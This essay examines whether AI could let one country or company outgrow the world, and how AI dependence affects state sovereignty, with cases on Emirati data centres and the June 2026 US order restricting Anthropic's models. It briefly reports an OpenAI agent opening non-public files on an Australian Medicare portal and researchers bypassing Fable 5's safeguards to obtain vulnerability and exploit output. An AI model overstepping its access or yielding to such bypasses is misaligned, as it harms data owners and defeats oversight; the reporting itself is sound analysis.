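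If AI can improve only some parts of AI development, acceleration may come in spurts. Suppose half the computing needed to train a model goes to a process that AI can optimise and half to one that it cannot. Even if AI cut the first half to nothing, training would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may get much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. A developer could then be far ahead in AI research while its country grew little faster than others. Premise 4 holds only if the gains reach farms, factories and hospitals.

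Self-sustaining acceleration in AI would not necessarily favour one leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field accelerate, even when no organisation could do so alone. If the model is right, a leader that stopped sharing might slow its own progress as well as everyone else's.

### What the leader would have to buy or keep secret

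A country can widen its lead only if others cannot share in its faster growth, and trade lets them share in it. Two countries that trade freely grow more like one larger economy. Forethought therefore concludes that the United States, with a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries. To outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, a country would first need more than half of world output.

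Forethought thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, the American share would go from 25 to about 73 percent. But Britain started from a much smaller share and never came close to producing half of the world's output. America and its allies together already produce more than half, so an alliance would have an easier start, but its members would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, and that a single country can forbid part of itself from breaking away.

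No country makes everything it needs for this kind of growth. American AI developers already rely on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, and an expanding robot industry would also need raw materials and factories in many places. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third, in which case a leader with 60 percent of world output would keep that share. But if the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to two thirds, its share would drop to 43 percent, below the level at which it could manage alone. Forethought thinks gradual decoupling or a trade deal that keeps the leader ahead is more likely. A country that expected to double its output every year might well accept a few months of lower output, but replacing suppliers such as ASML and TSMC would probably take years.

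A further problem is that the country with the best AI models may not have the fastest-growing industry, because the factories may be elsewhere. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build robots using German machines. Competition between AI suppliers determines how much of the gain the German firms keep, but either way the robots are in Germany and build the next generation there. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to develop AI but win the industrial one.

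Copying seems to be the biggest obstacle to outgrowing the rest of the world. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology from abroad. According to Forethought, OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with more computing power. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they can use, and take apart robots and chips. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales, and those companies would fear losing the customers to foreign competitors. Forethought thinks the United States or China could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized the state from inside might make that effort, or an American-led bloc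 might make it against authoritarian states by extending today's export controls on chips.

A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else unless others attacked or embargoed it. Having AI systems do the research would help protect methods that stayed inside a data centre, but not products that customers abroad could use or dismantle.

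A follower's delay matters more when growth is faster. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If an otherwise equal follower were also four months behind in industrial technology, and both sides doubled their output every year, the leader's output would be only 26 percent larger than the follower's. If both doubled every month, it would be 16 times as large. Either way, the follower would reach the leader's present output four months later, but with monthly doubling the leader might have used those months to make its lead permanent.

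One way to outgrow the rest of the world would be to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected solar energy in space could have vastly more energy than anyone could produce on Earth. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of these resources if others had the technology to compete for them. Forethought therefore considers space more useful for preserving a lead than for creating one, unless whoever arrives first can take nearly everything.

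### Whether a company could do it

To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would first have to gain a monopoly on the best AI, for example by automating its research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy enough. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nine times to reach $512 trillion. If it had nine months, its capital would have to double every month. If doubling took a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of what everyone else owned.

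Forethought's author would bet against monthly doubling soon after AI can do all human work, but has since written that even more advanced AI might speed up production enough to reach that rate. Copying should be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can decide which sales to make without first stopping hundreds of other firms from selling. Governments would still have to let it build industry that it could use to make weapons. Forethought calls the outcome "unlikely" but "surprisingly plausible". The calculation supports "unlikely" much better, because the company would have to do in months what a country could spread over decades.

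### How a large lead differs from domination

Forethought presents economic growth as a peaceful route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government, and states could create one by treaty without any of them having a decisive advantage. An actor with a decisive advantage could choose not to use it.

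A country that produced 60 or even 90 percent of world output might still have to respect a rival with nuclear weapons. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field, would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival can keep its command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave enough for a terrible retaliation. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a country get its way while losing almost nothing. A government with only a decisive advantage might be sure to win a war and still prefer trade.

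*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for weapons. AI might help a state invent cyberweapons or drones that let it subdue opponents while nuclear deterrence still held. It might also find every submarine and mobile launcher, or provide a nearly perfect missile defence. A rival's survival would then depend on that state's goodwill, a situation the paper calls a strategic monopoly. A much larger economy would help a state develop and produce such weapons, but this would take time, and rivals could see the factories being built.

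### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before any country or company outgrows the rest of the world. If one state seemed close to controlling a superintelligence, others could sabotage the project, escalating from covert interference in training to attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the major powers are already in this position. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that frontier data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have weak security, and that attackers could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.

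Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss an important advance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack without reason. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss objections from David Abecassis, who fears that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They also quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because victims may not know who attacked them.

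Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that sabotage can delay a project even if the threat of it deters nobody and the saboteur stays unknown. A state that insisted on racing would also have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow it down. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is less convincing as an argument for stability, because a state that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong state.

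Delaney puts numbers on this debate, with China as the state that fears an American lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The other 75 percent includes cases in which China keeps up by copying or superintelligence turns out not to threaten it, so it is not the chance of American domination.

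Two RAND essays suggest less dangerous ways to reduce the fear of falling behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience could help a country survive a sudden attack, but it would do little for a country whose rival was growing much faster.

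Sabotage could also work against slow growth, since an industrial expansion would take years and rivals could watch it by satellite. But only a few states could threaten American or Chinese data centres without risking devastating retaliation. If this form of deterrence, known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), succeeded, it would keep the United States and China from outgrowing each other, but both could still outgrow everyone else.

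## What sovereignty and borders are, and which parts can be lost

States and their borders might matter less if one country or company pulled far ahead in AI, or could cut others off from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority is a right to command that people accept as legitimate, and someone can have power without it. A robber with a gun can make a shopkeeper open the till, but has no authority over her. An AI supplier could likewise have great power over a country without anyone thinking it had a right to give orders there.

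In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Armed guards at a data centre, for instance, need a government's permission to carry their weapons.

### Four kinds of sovereignty

In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Krasner (2001) distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty. All the examples below except Taiwan are his.

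| Kind of sovereignty | What it gives a state | A state that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | Other states accept it as an equal that can sign treaties | Taiwan, which governs itself but has formal recognition from few states |
| Freedom from outside authority | No foreign actor has authority over its institutions | The communist states of Eastern Europe, despite their full recognition |
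| Control over what crosses its borders | It can regulate movements of goods, money, people and information | Somalia in the late 1990s |
| Effective control at home | Its institutions can regulate what happens on its territory | Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, in the 1990s, although other states still recognised it |

Recognition and freedom from outside authority concern a state's rights, while border control concerns its ability to act. Control at home involves both, since a government needs people to accept its institutions and obey them. Smugglers who evade customs reduce a state's control over its borders without gaining any right to govern.

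Krasner's main historical finding is that states have rarely had all four together. In the eighteenth century, two legal theorists, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff, formulated the rule against interfering in other states, though people often trace it to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. The United States formally accepted the rule only in the 1930s. According to Krasner, every major peace treaty since 1648 has violated the model of the sovereign state in some way. In the nineteenth century, committees of foreign bondholders regulated the finances of some Balkan states, and more recently the International Monetary Fund has attached conditions to its loans. Krasner's earlier book *Sovereignty* concludes that political leaders have usually honoured the rules on recognition but have taken the rule against outside interference less seriously.

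Krasner also separates the breaches by how they come about. Rulers sometimes give up part of their freedom voluntarily. They may make a commitment that doesn't depend on what others do, such as a human rights accord, or a contract, in which each side's promise depends on the other's and nobody is left worse off. The European Union's members set up a common court by contract. Stronger states can also coerce weaker ones with threats, which leaves the weaker ones worse off, or impose their wishes on a state too weak to refuse.

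Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether the system of sovereign states began in 1648. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Philpott defends the traditional date, and notes that states intervened in one another's religious affairs much less often afterwards. Whenever the system began, Krasner's finding means that a country that relies on foreign AI is not losing something all states used to have. Anyone arguing that AI makes states matter less would have to show that it reduces their sovereignty more deeply, or in more countries, than empires, creditors and allies have. But a common kind of breach can still be serious, as it was for Poles in 1950, whose government answered to Moscow.

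### What borders do

A border marks where one state's authority ends and another's begins. Simmons (2019), in *Borders Rules*, calls this the overriding historical function of borders, and adds that governments now also use them for security and to filter who and what comes in. A border limits where a state's law applies. IOM's *Theory and types of borders*, a guide from the UN's migration agency, cites the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration for the principle that a state has exclusive jurisdiction over people and property in its territory. Borders also limit where a state's officials can collect taxes and define the territory its army defends. People belong to a modern state mainly by living inside its borders, whatever their family, tribe or religion.

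AI puts more strain on some of these functions than on others. A developer can serve customers in a country where it has no staff, office or property, so the local police have nobody to visit and the tax authority has little to tax. Customs officers cannot inspect an encrypted conversation with a model abroad as easily as they can a crate, though a government can try to block the whole service. Membership has changed least, and governments may use it to control AI. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, for example, based its restrictions on nationality.

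States have kept their borders even as traffic across them has grown. Simmons estimates that the number of places where major roads cross an international border probably tripled between 1995 and 2016. Over roughly the same period, many governments increased their presence at the border, and some built walls and fences. Governments may react to AI in a similar way.

### AI sovereignty

Many governments now say that they want sovereign AI. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Since a country can control its data but not its chips, it is more informative to name the layer than to call a country sovereign or dependent. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, distinguish four layers: data, compute, models and norms. By norms they mean that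 AI systems reflect local languages and values. They combine the layers in an index:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Here D, C, M and N measure control over each layer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w, which add up to 1, represent the government's priorities. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 for both data and norms, 0.7 for models and 0.1 for compute gets 0.65 overall. It would have almost nothing to run its models on if its foreign supplier of compute stopped serving it, even though its overall score suggests it is fairly secure. Singh and Sengupta partly allow for this by giving countries extra credit for model control in proportion to D × C, so weakness in either data or compute reduces the credit. A country can still score fairly well on their index with a layer missing, so a government worried about being cut off should probably look at its lowest score first.

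The norms layer is different because foreign values can influence a country without giving foreigners authority over it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies Krasner's four senses of sovereignty to AI and gives the example of Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. OpenAI's GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed, which encouraged South Koreans to develop their own models. A foreign newspaper could print the same description without reducing South Korea's sovereignty in any of Krasner's senses. It would be different if a ministry had to rely on the model's output to draw maps or decide a fishing case.

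AI sovereignty is also different from self-sufficiency, which means making everything at home. Even US developers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. A country that runs an open-weight model on chips it already owns controls that service for as long as the chips last, even though it made neither the model nor the chips. Singh and Sengupta recommend opening up to foreign technology until the benefit of a little more openness equals the additional risk. Their formula assumes that risk rises steadily with openness, which suits many small dependencies better than reliance on a single supplier whose departure would stop everything.

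A country can store its data at home and still lack full control over it, because a foreign company may operate the data centre. Under the American CLOUD Act, US authorities can require American providers to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe that keep customers' data there. Yew and colleagues report that critics call these services "sovereignty washing" when the American company still controls the operations.

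Yew and colleagues compare these AI services with the oil concessions of the twentieth century. They quote a historian's remark that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was the location of the oil. New contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal control, but a government that could not examine a company's operations might still have only token authority over it. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell one. This difference probably makes a country that buys AI more vulnerable, since an AI company can withdraw its service, while an oil company had to leave the oilfield behind.

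### Emirati land and American chips

The United Arab Emirates is the most visible case in which having AI on a country's territory does not mean controlling it. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts should start operating before the end of the year.

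The chips are American, and the US government decides who may import them. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), a rule from July 2026 lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they will need renewed approval from Washington unless they have become American companies. Buying from AMD or Qualcomm instead of Nvidia would not avoid this requirement, because their chips need the same American approvals. Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026) reports that critics fear the computing capacity could end up rented to China.

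Nobody seems to know what becoming an American company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists three possibilities: incorporation in an American state, the sale of a majority stake, or a separate American-controlled board for the most sensitive parts of the business. Export control specialists said they had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether to take it seriously. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status rather than restructure the companies.

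Other states still recognise the Emirates, and Emirati courts and police have authority over the campus. An export licence does not breach Emirati sovereignty, because the United States is controlling what leaves its own territory, and no state has ever had a general right to buy another's goods. The ownership condition is more serious. If G42 became American to keep its chips, a foreign government would have decided who owns one of the country's most important companies, and the Emirates would have lost some of their freedom from outside authority. In Krasner's terms, this would be a contract if the chips left the Emirates better off even on those conditions. It would look more like coercion if Washington let them build an economy around the chips and then demanded more in return for letting them keep the chips. Each new data centre makes it harder for the Emirates to refuse, so an arrangement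 that starts as a contract could become coercion without any change in its wording.

The Emirates have also lost some control at home in a more traditional way, through attack by another state. Clancy and Naugle write that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Emirates on 1 March 2026 and later threatened the Stargate data centre, part of the new campus. EnterpriseAM reports that in September Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Those customers' data would have been safer with a second copy abroad than kept entirely in the country.

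### An agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An inquiry followed. The incident reduced Australia's control over what crosses its borders, because a foreign company's software reached the files. It also reduced the government's control at home, because part of governing is deciding who may read government files.

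Opening the files did not reduce Australia's freedom from outside authority, because access to a file gives nobody the right to govern the people described in it. That might be different if a foreign government had ordered the agent to open them. Even then, most people would call it espionage, and states have spied on one another for centuries without losing their sovereignty.

A government can reassert its authority through an inquiry, but the inquiry's success may depend on foreign cooperation. To find out why an agent acted as it did, investigators need records of its instructions and of each step it took, and these are usually on the developer's machines. If the developer has an office or many customers in the country, the government has some means of making it cooperate. Otherwise, the government must ask the company to help voluntarily or go through the host state. A government in that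 position may know that its rules were broken but be unable to establish who is responsible.

### Britain's nuclear missiles

Britain depends on the United States for a weapon that many people regard as the ultimate guarantee of its independence. It builds its own nuclear submarines and makes its own warheads, but its Trident missiles are American and come from a shared stock that the United States maintains in Georgia. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission. The Trident Commission, a cross-party group of British politicians and experts, concluded in 2014 that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, Britain's nuclear force would probably last for months rather than years.

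British officials distinguish independence in using the missiles, which Britain has, from independence in obtaining them, which it lacks. Its recognition, border control and control at home are intact. Its freedom from outside authority is also intact on an ordinary day, because no American official takes part in a decision to fire, but Britain is exposed to American pressure over a longer period. In 1962, for example, the United States cancelled Skybolt, an American missile that Britain had chosen for its bombers. Britain then negotiated for Polaris submarine missiles and agreed to commit them to NATO except where its "supreme national interests" were at stake. This agreement was a contract in Krasner's sense, and it loosely limited how Britain would use its own force.

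Trident is an encouraging precedent for countries that depend on foreign AI, because it shows that a state can rely on an ally for something vital and still make its own decisions. But Britain has the missiles aboard its submarines, so if it quarrelled with Washington, it would have months to negotiate or find an alternative. A country that uses a model running in a foreign data centre might have no time at all. It would be in a position closer to Britain's if it had its own copy of the model and the chips to run it.

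### A state run on a foreign model

In the most extreme case, which is still imaginary, a recognised state runs its courts, police and factories on an AI model that a foreign company provides. The model drafts every judgment, sends out the police patrols and plans production. Judges and ministers sign what it produces and seldom change it. The country holds elections, sends ambassadors abroad and has a seat at the United Nations.

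The state's legal recognition is unaffected, and its control at home may have improved, with quicker courts and less tax evasion. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes sovereignty over AI from sovereignty through AI. This state would have very little sovereignty over AI but plenty through it.

Whether the country has also lost its freedom from outside authority depends on what the supplier does. If the company only runs the model as the government asks, it has power it is not using, although ministers may become careful not to offend it. If the company's rules forbid the model to help with blasphemy prosecutions, a foreign company has decided which of the country's laws its courts can enforce, even though many people would welcome that rule. The company's host state might also order it to change how the model treats a particular minority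 or opposition party. This would resemble Soviet control of Eastern Europe but be less visible. The host state could reach every courtroom overnight through a software update, without the loyal people Moscow needed in each country's government.

Weber's lecture suggests why this loss would be so large. He argued that rulers need a loyal staff and control over the material means of administration. In his account, the modern state arose when princes took the means of administration, war and finance from nobles and others who had held them in their own right. A government that ran on a foreign AI model would again be giving many of those means to someone else, this time outside its territory.

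The imagined state relies on its supplier more heavily than most governments rely on Microsoft, whose software they use without anyone thinking they have stopped being sovereign. A word processor does not recommend verdicts, and a court that lost it could keep working on paper for a while. Two practical tests separate the imagined state from an ordinary customer: whether it could keep its courts and police running for a month without the supplier, and whether it would notice if the model's judgments gradually changed. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates can introduce foreign dependencies even into a model that a country controlled at the start. A government could test each update before accepting it, but only if the supplier let it keep using the old version in the meantime.

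Yew and colleagues say that a company's ability to cut off its customers is arguably a form of sovereignty. They draw on the political theorist Carl Schmitt, for whom the sovereign is whoever can decide that the normal rules do not apply. Calling this ability sovereignty seems to stretch the word too far. An electricity company can disconnect a house, but a court can order it to restore the supply. An AI company's decision would be sovereign in Schmitt's sense only if no court or government could reverse it.

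Abu Dhabi is a partial real example. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements there in November 2026, including some on AI in the public sector. According to *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026), the state oil company ADNOC will use an OpenAI platform to coordinate production and trading. ADNOC expects to prepare plans in hours instead of months, while its experts keep control of the key decisions. The company may find it hard to return to its old methods once it has reorganised its work around faster planning, though this is still far from a state run on a foreign model.

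### The forecast that territory would stop mattering

Long before today's AI, some writers expected technology to dissolve territorial states. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg argued that the size and strength of governments depend on how much can be gained through violence. Factories were expensive and could not move, so a large state could protect and tax them easily. Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that computers would turn much of the world's wealth into information, which owners could encrypt and keep anywhere. High earners would then shop around for governments as they shop for insurance. States that tried to tax them heavily would lose them, and the large welfare state would collapse for lack of money.

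Parts of this have come true. The book anticipated digital money outside government control more than a decade before Bitcoin, and many countries now compete for wealthy residents with special visas and low taxes. But taxes in rich countries still average about a third of national output, slightly more than in 1997. Governments also require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers, and dozens of governments have agreed to share information about transactions from 2027. The nation state has not broken up either, and the United Nations has grown from 185 members when the book appeared to 193 now.

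Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, proposed a more practical plan in *The Network State* (2022). An online community with shared values would organise itself, build an economy based on cryptocurrency, and buy land in different countries. When it had enough people, money and land, it would seek diplomatic recognition from existing states. There is a precedent for private organisations with public powers, because companies have governed territory in the past. But Srinivasan's plan still depends on states, because at least one must grant recognition, and none has yet recognised a network state. His Network School opened in 2024 in Malaysia, where its students live under Malaysian law.

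Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, has gone further, with its own regulations and low taxes under a special Honduran law. Honduras repealed that law in 2022. Later that year, the company behind Próspera responded by claiming almost $11 billion from Honduras at an international tribunal, under a trade agreement between states. In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional. If the company won its claim, Honduras would lose some freedom from outside authority, but through a treaty it had signed, as Krasner would expect.

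AI makes the original forecast less plausible by the forecast's own reasoning. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought states grew strong when wealth took the form of large, fixed installations, and AI depends on data centres, chip factories and power stations, which are among the most expensive fixed installations in the world. A trained model is easier to move, since a thief can copy it onto a few drives, but it is of little use without a data centre to run it. Governments can tax these buildings, and Iran's attack showed that armies can reach them. Srivastava and Bullock also expect technology companies to cooperate and quarrel with governments, but not to replace them.

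Every data centre stands on some state's territory, which is a strong argument against the idea that AI will escape the control of all states. But this mainly reassures the states that have the data centres. A Kenyan ministry that relies on a model in Texas gains nothing from the data centre's location. The American government, as well as the company, could stop the service.

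## When a supplier can cut off a country

Premise 5 is that suppliers can withhold what others need. A developer that keeps its model in its own data centres can stop serving a country, and its host state can order it to. Either gains power over the country only if that country's government would make concessions to keep the service.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A controls, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. A village with one well depends heavily on the well's owner. A second well reduces the owner's power even if nobody drinks from it, because the villagers could. If the owner has no other income, he also depends on the villagers' payments, which gives them some power over him.

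The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied similar reasoning to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade brings a state useful goods, but it also gives the state influence over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped. That influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard it would be for the partner to trade with someone else. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Bulgaria would therefore have suffered far more than Germany if the trade had ended.

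Germany often paid its smaller neighbours more than the world price for their crops, which made it harder for them to sell anywhere else. A low price for AI may likewise attract customers who later find it hard to leave, so it is not evidence that the supplier lacks power over them.

### What makes a threat strong

A threat by a company or its host state to cut off a service is strong when the service matters to the country, substitutes are poor, and whoever makes the threat would lose little by carrying it out. The first two conditions come from Emerson's definition of dependence. The third comes from applying that definition in the other direction, since a company or state that needs the country's money or goodwill will hesitate to cut off the service.

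The first two conditions combine into a rough measure:

exposure = s × (1 − r)

where s is the share of a country's output that relies on the service and r is the fraction of that output which a substitute would recover. Take an invented country that produces $500 billion a year. A tenth of that, $50 billion, relies on a foreign frontier model. If the supplier stops serving the country, its firms and ministries switch to an open-weight model and recover four fifths of the $50 billion. They lose the other $10 billion, so the country's exposure is 2 percent of output. It might have been paying the supplier only $1 billion a year, which makes the bill a poor guide to the danger.

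The 2 percent figure also depends on everyone switching at once. If switching takes three months and all the dependent work stops in the meantime, the country loses 2.5 percent of a year's output in those months and another 1.5 percent over the rest of the year. This doubles the first year's loss to 4 percent, so preparing a substitute in advance can matter as much as how good the substitute is.

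Exposure limits what a sender can demand. Suppose the sender wants a concession that would cost the country 1 percent of its output for as long as the cut-off would last. With an exposure of 2 percent, giving in costs less only if the country thinks the sender is more likely than not to carry out the threat. If the substitute recovered 95 percent, exposure would fall to 0.5 percent, and the country should refuse even if it were certain to lose the service. It should also refuse if it expects the sender to make another demand next year.

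A company that cuts off a country loses the sales. When the company's host government orders the cutoff, the company still bears most of the loss, so the government can make threats that the company's shareholders would never accept. This suggests that the ability to cut off a country gives more leverage to host states than to companies.

### Hubs that can block or watch

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how one state can have this kind of power over many countries at once. New members tend to join the networks that others already use, as banks do with payment systems, so global networks tend to develop a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch the traffic, which they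 call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a service based in Belgium that banks use to send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funds. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under European sanctions that the United States had pushed for.

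Britain had both kinds of power over the telegraph a century earlier, when British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea cables. Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. German diplomats then had to use radio, which anyone could intercept, or neutral countries' cables. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in a telegram sent over an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

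Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits Farrell and Newman's account, although its hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. This chokepoint is weaker than SWIFT because a ministry that changes AI models only needs another model that can do the work. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with all the banks that stay, whatever it uses instead.

Supplying AI may let a host state learn more about other countries than handling their payments does. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later promised to give the US government its reports on threats before publishing them. These are sensible ways to catch hackers. But a foreign ministry that drafts its plans with a closed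 American model is sending them to a company that American courts can order to hand over data, and drafts reveal more than payment records do. A host state that values such information has a reason not to cut the customer off.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of an AI model for the first time. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme.

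At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), drawing on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

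Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

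The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique amounted to making a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept very little capability from foreign users.

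On 26 June Lutnick granted a partial exemption. As Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of his second letter, Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

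He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by the company's account, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it flagged harmless coding requests more often.

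Foreign and American customers still had unequal access after the licence requirement ended. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for the programme's foreign partners.

### A new use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company, without the public consultation that a general rule requires. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

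According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner.

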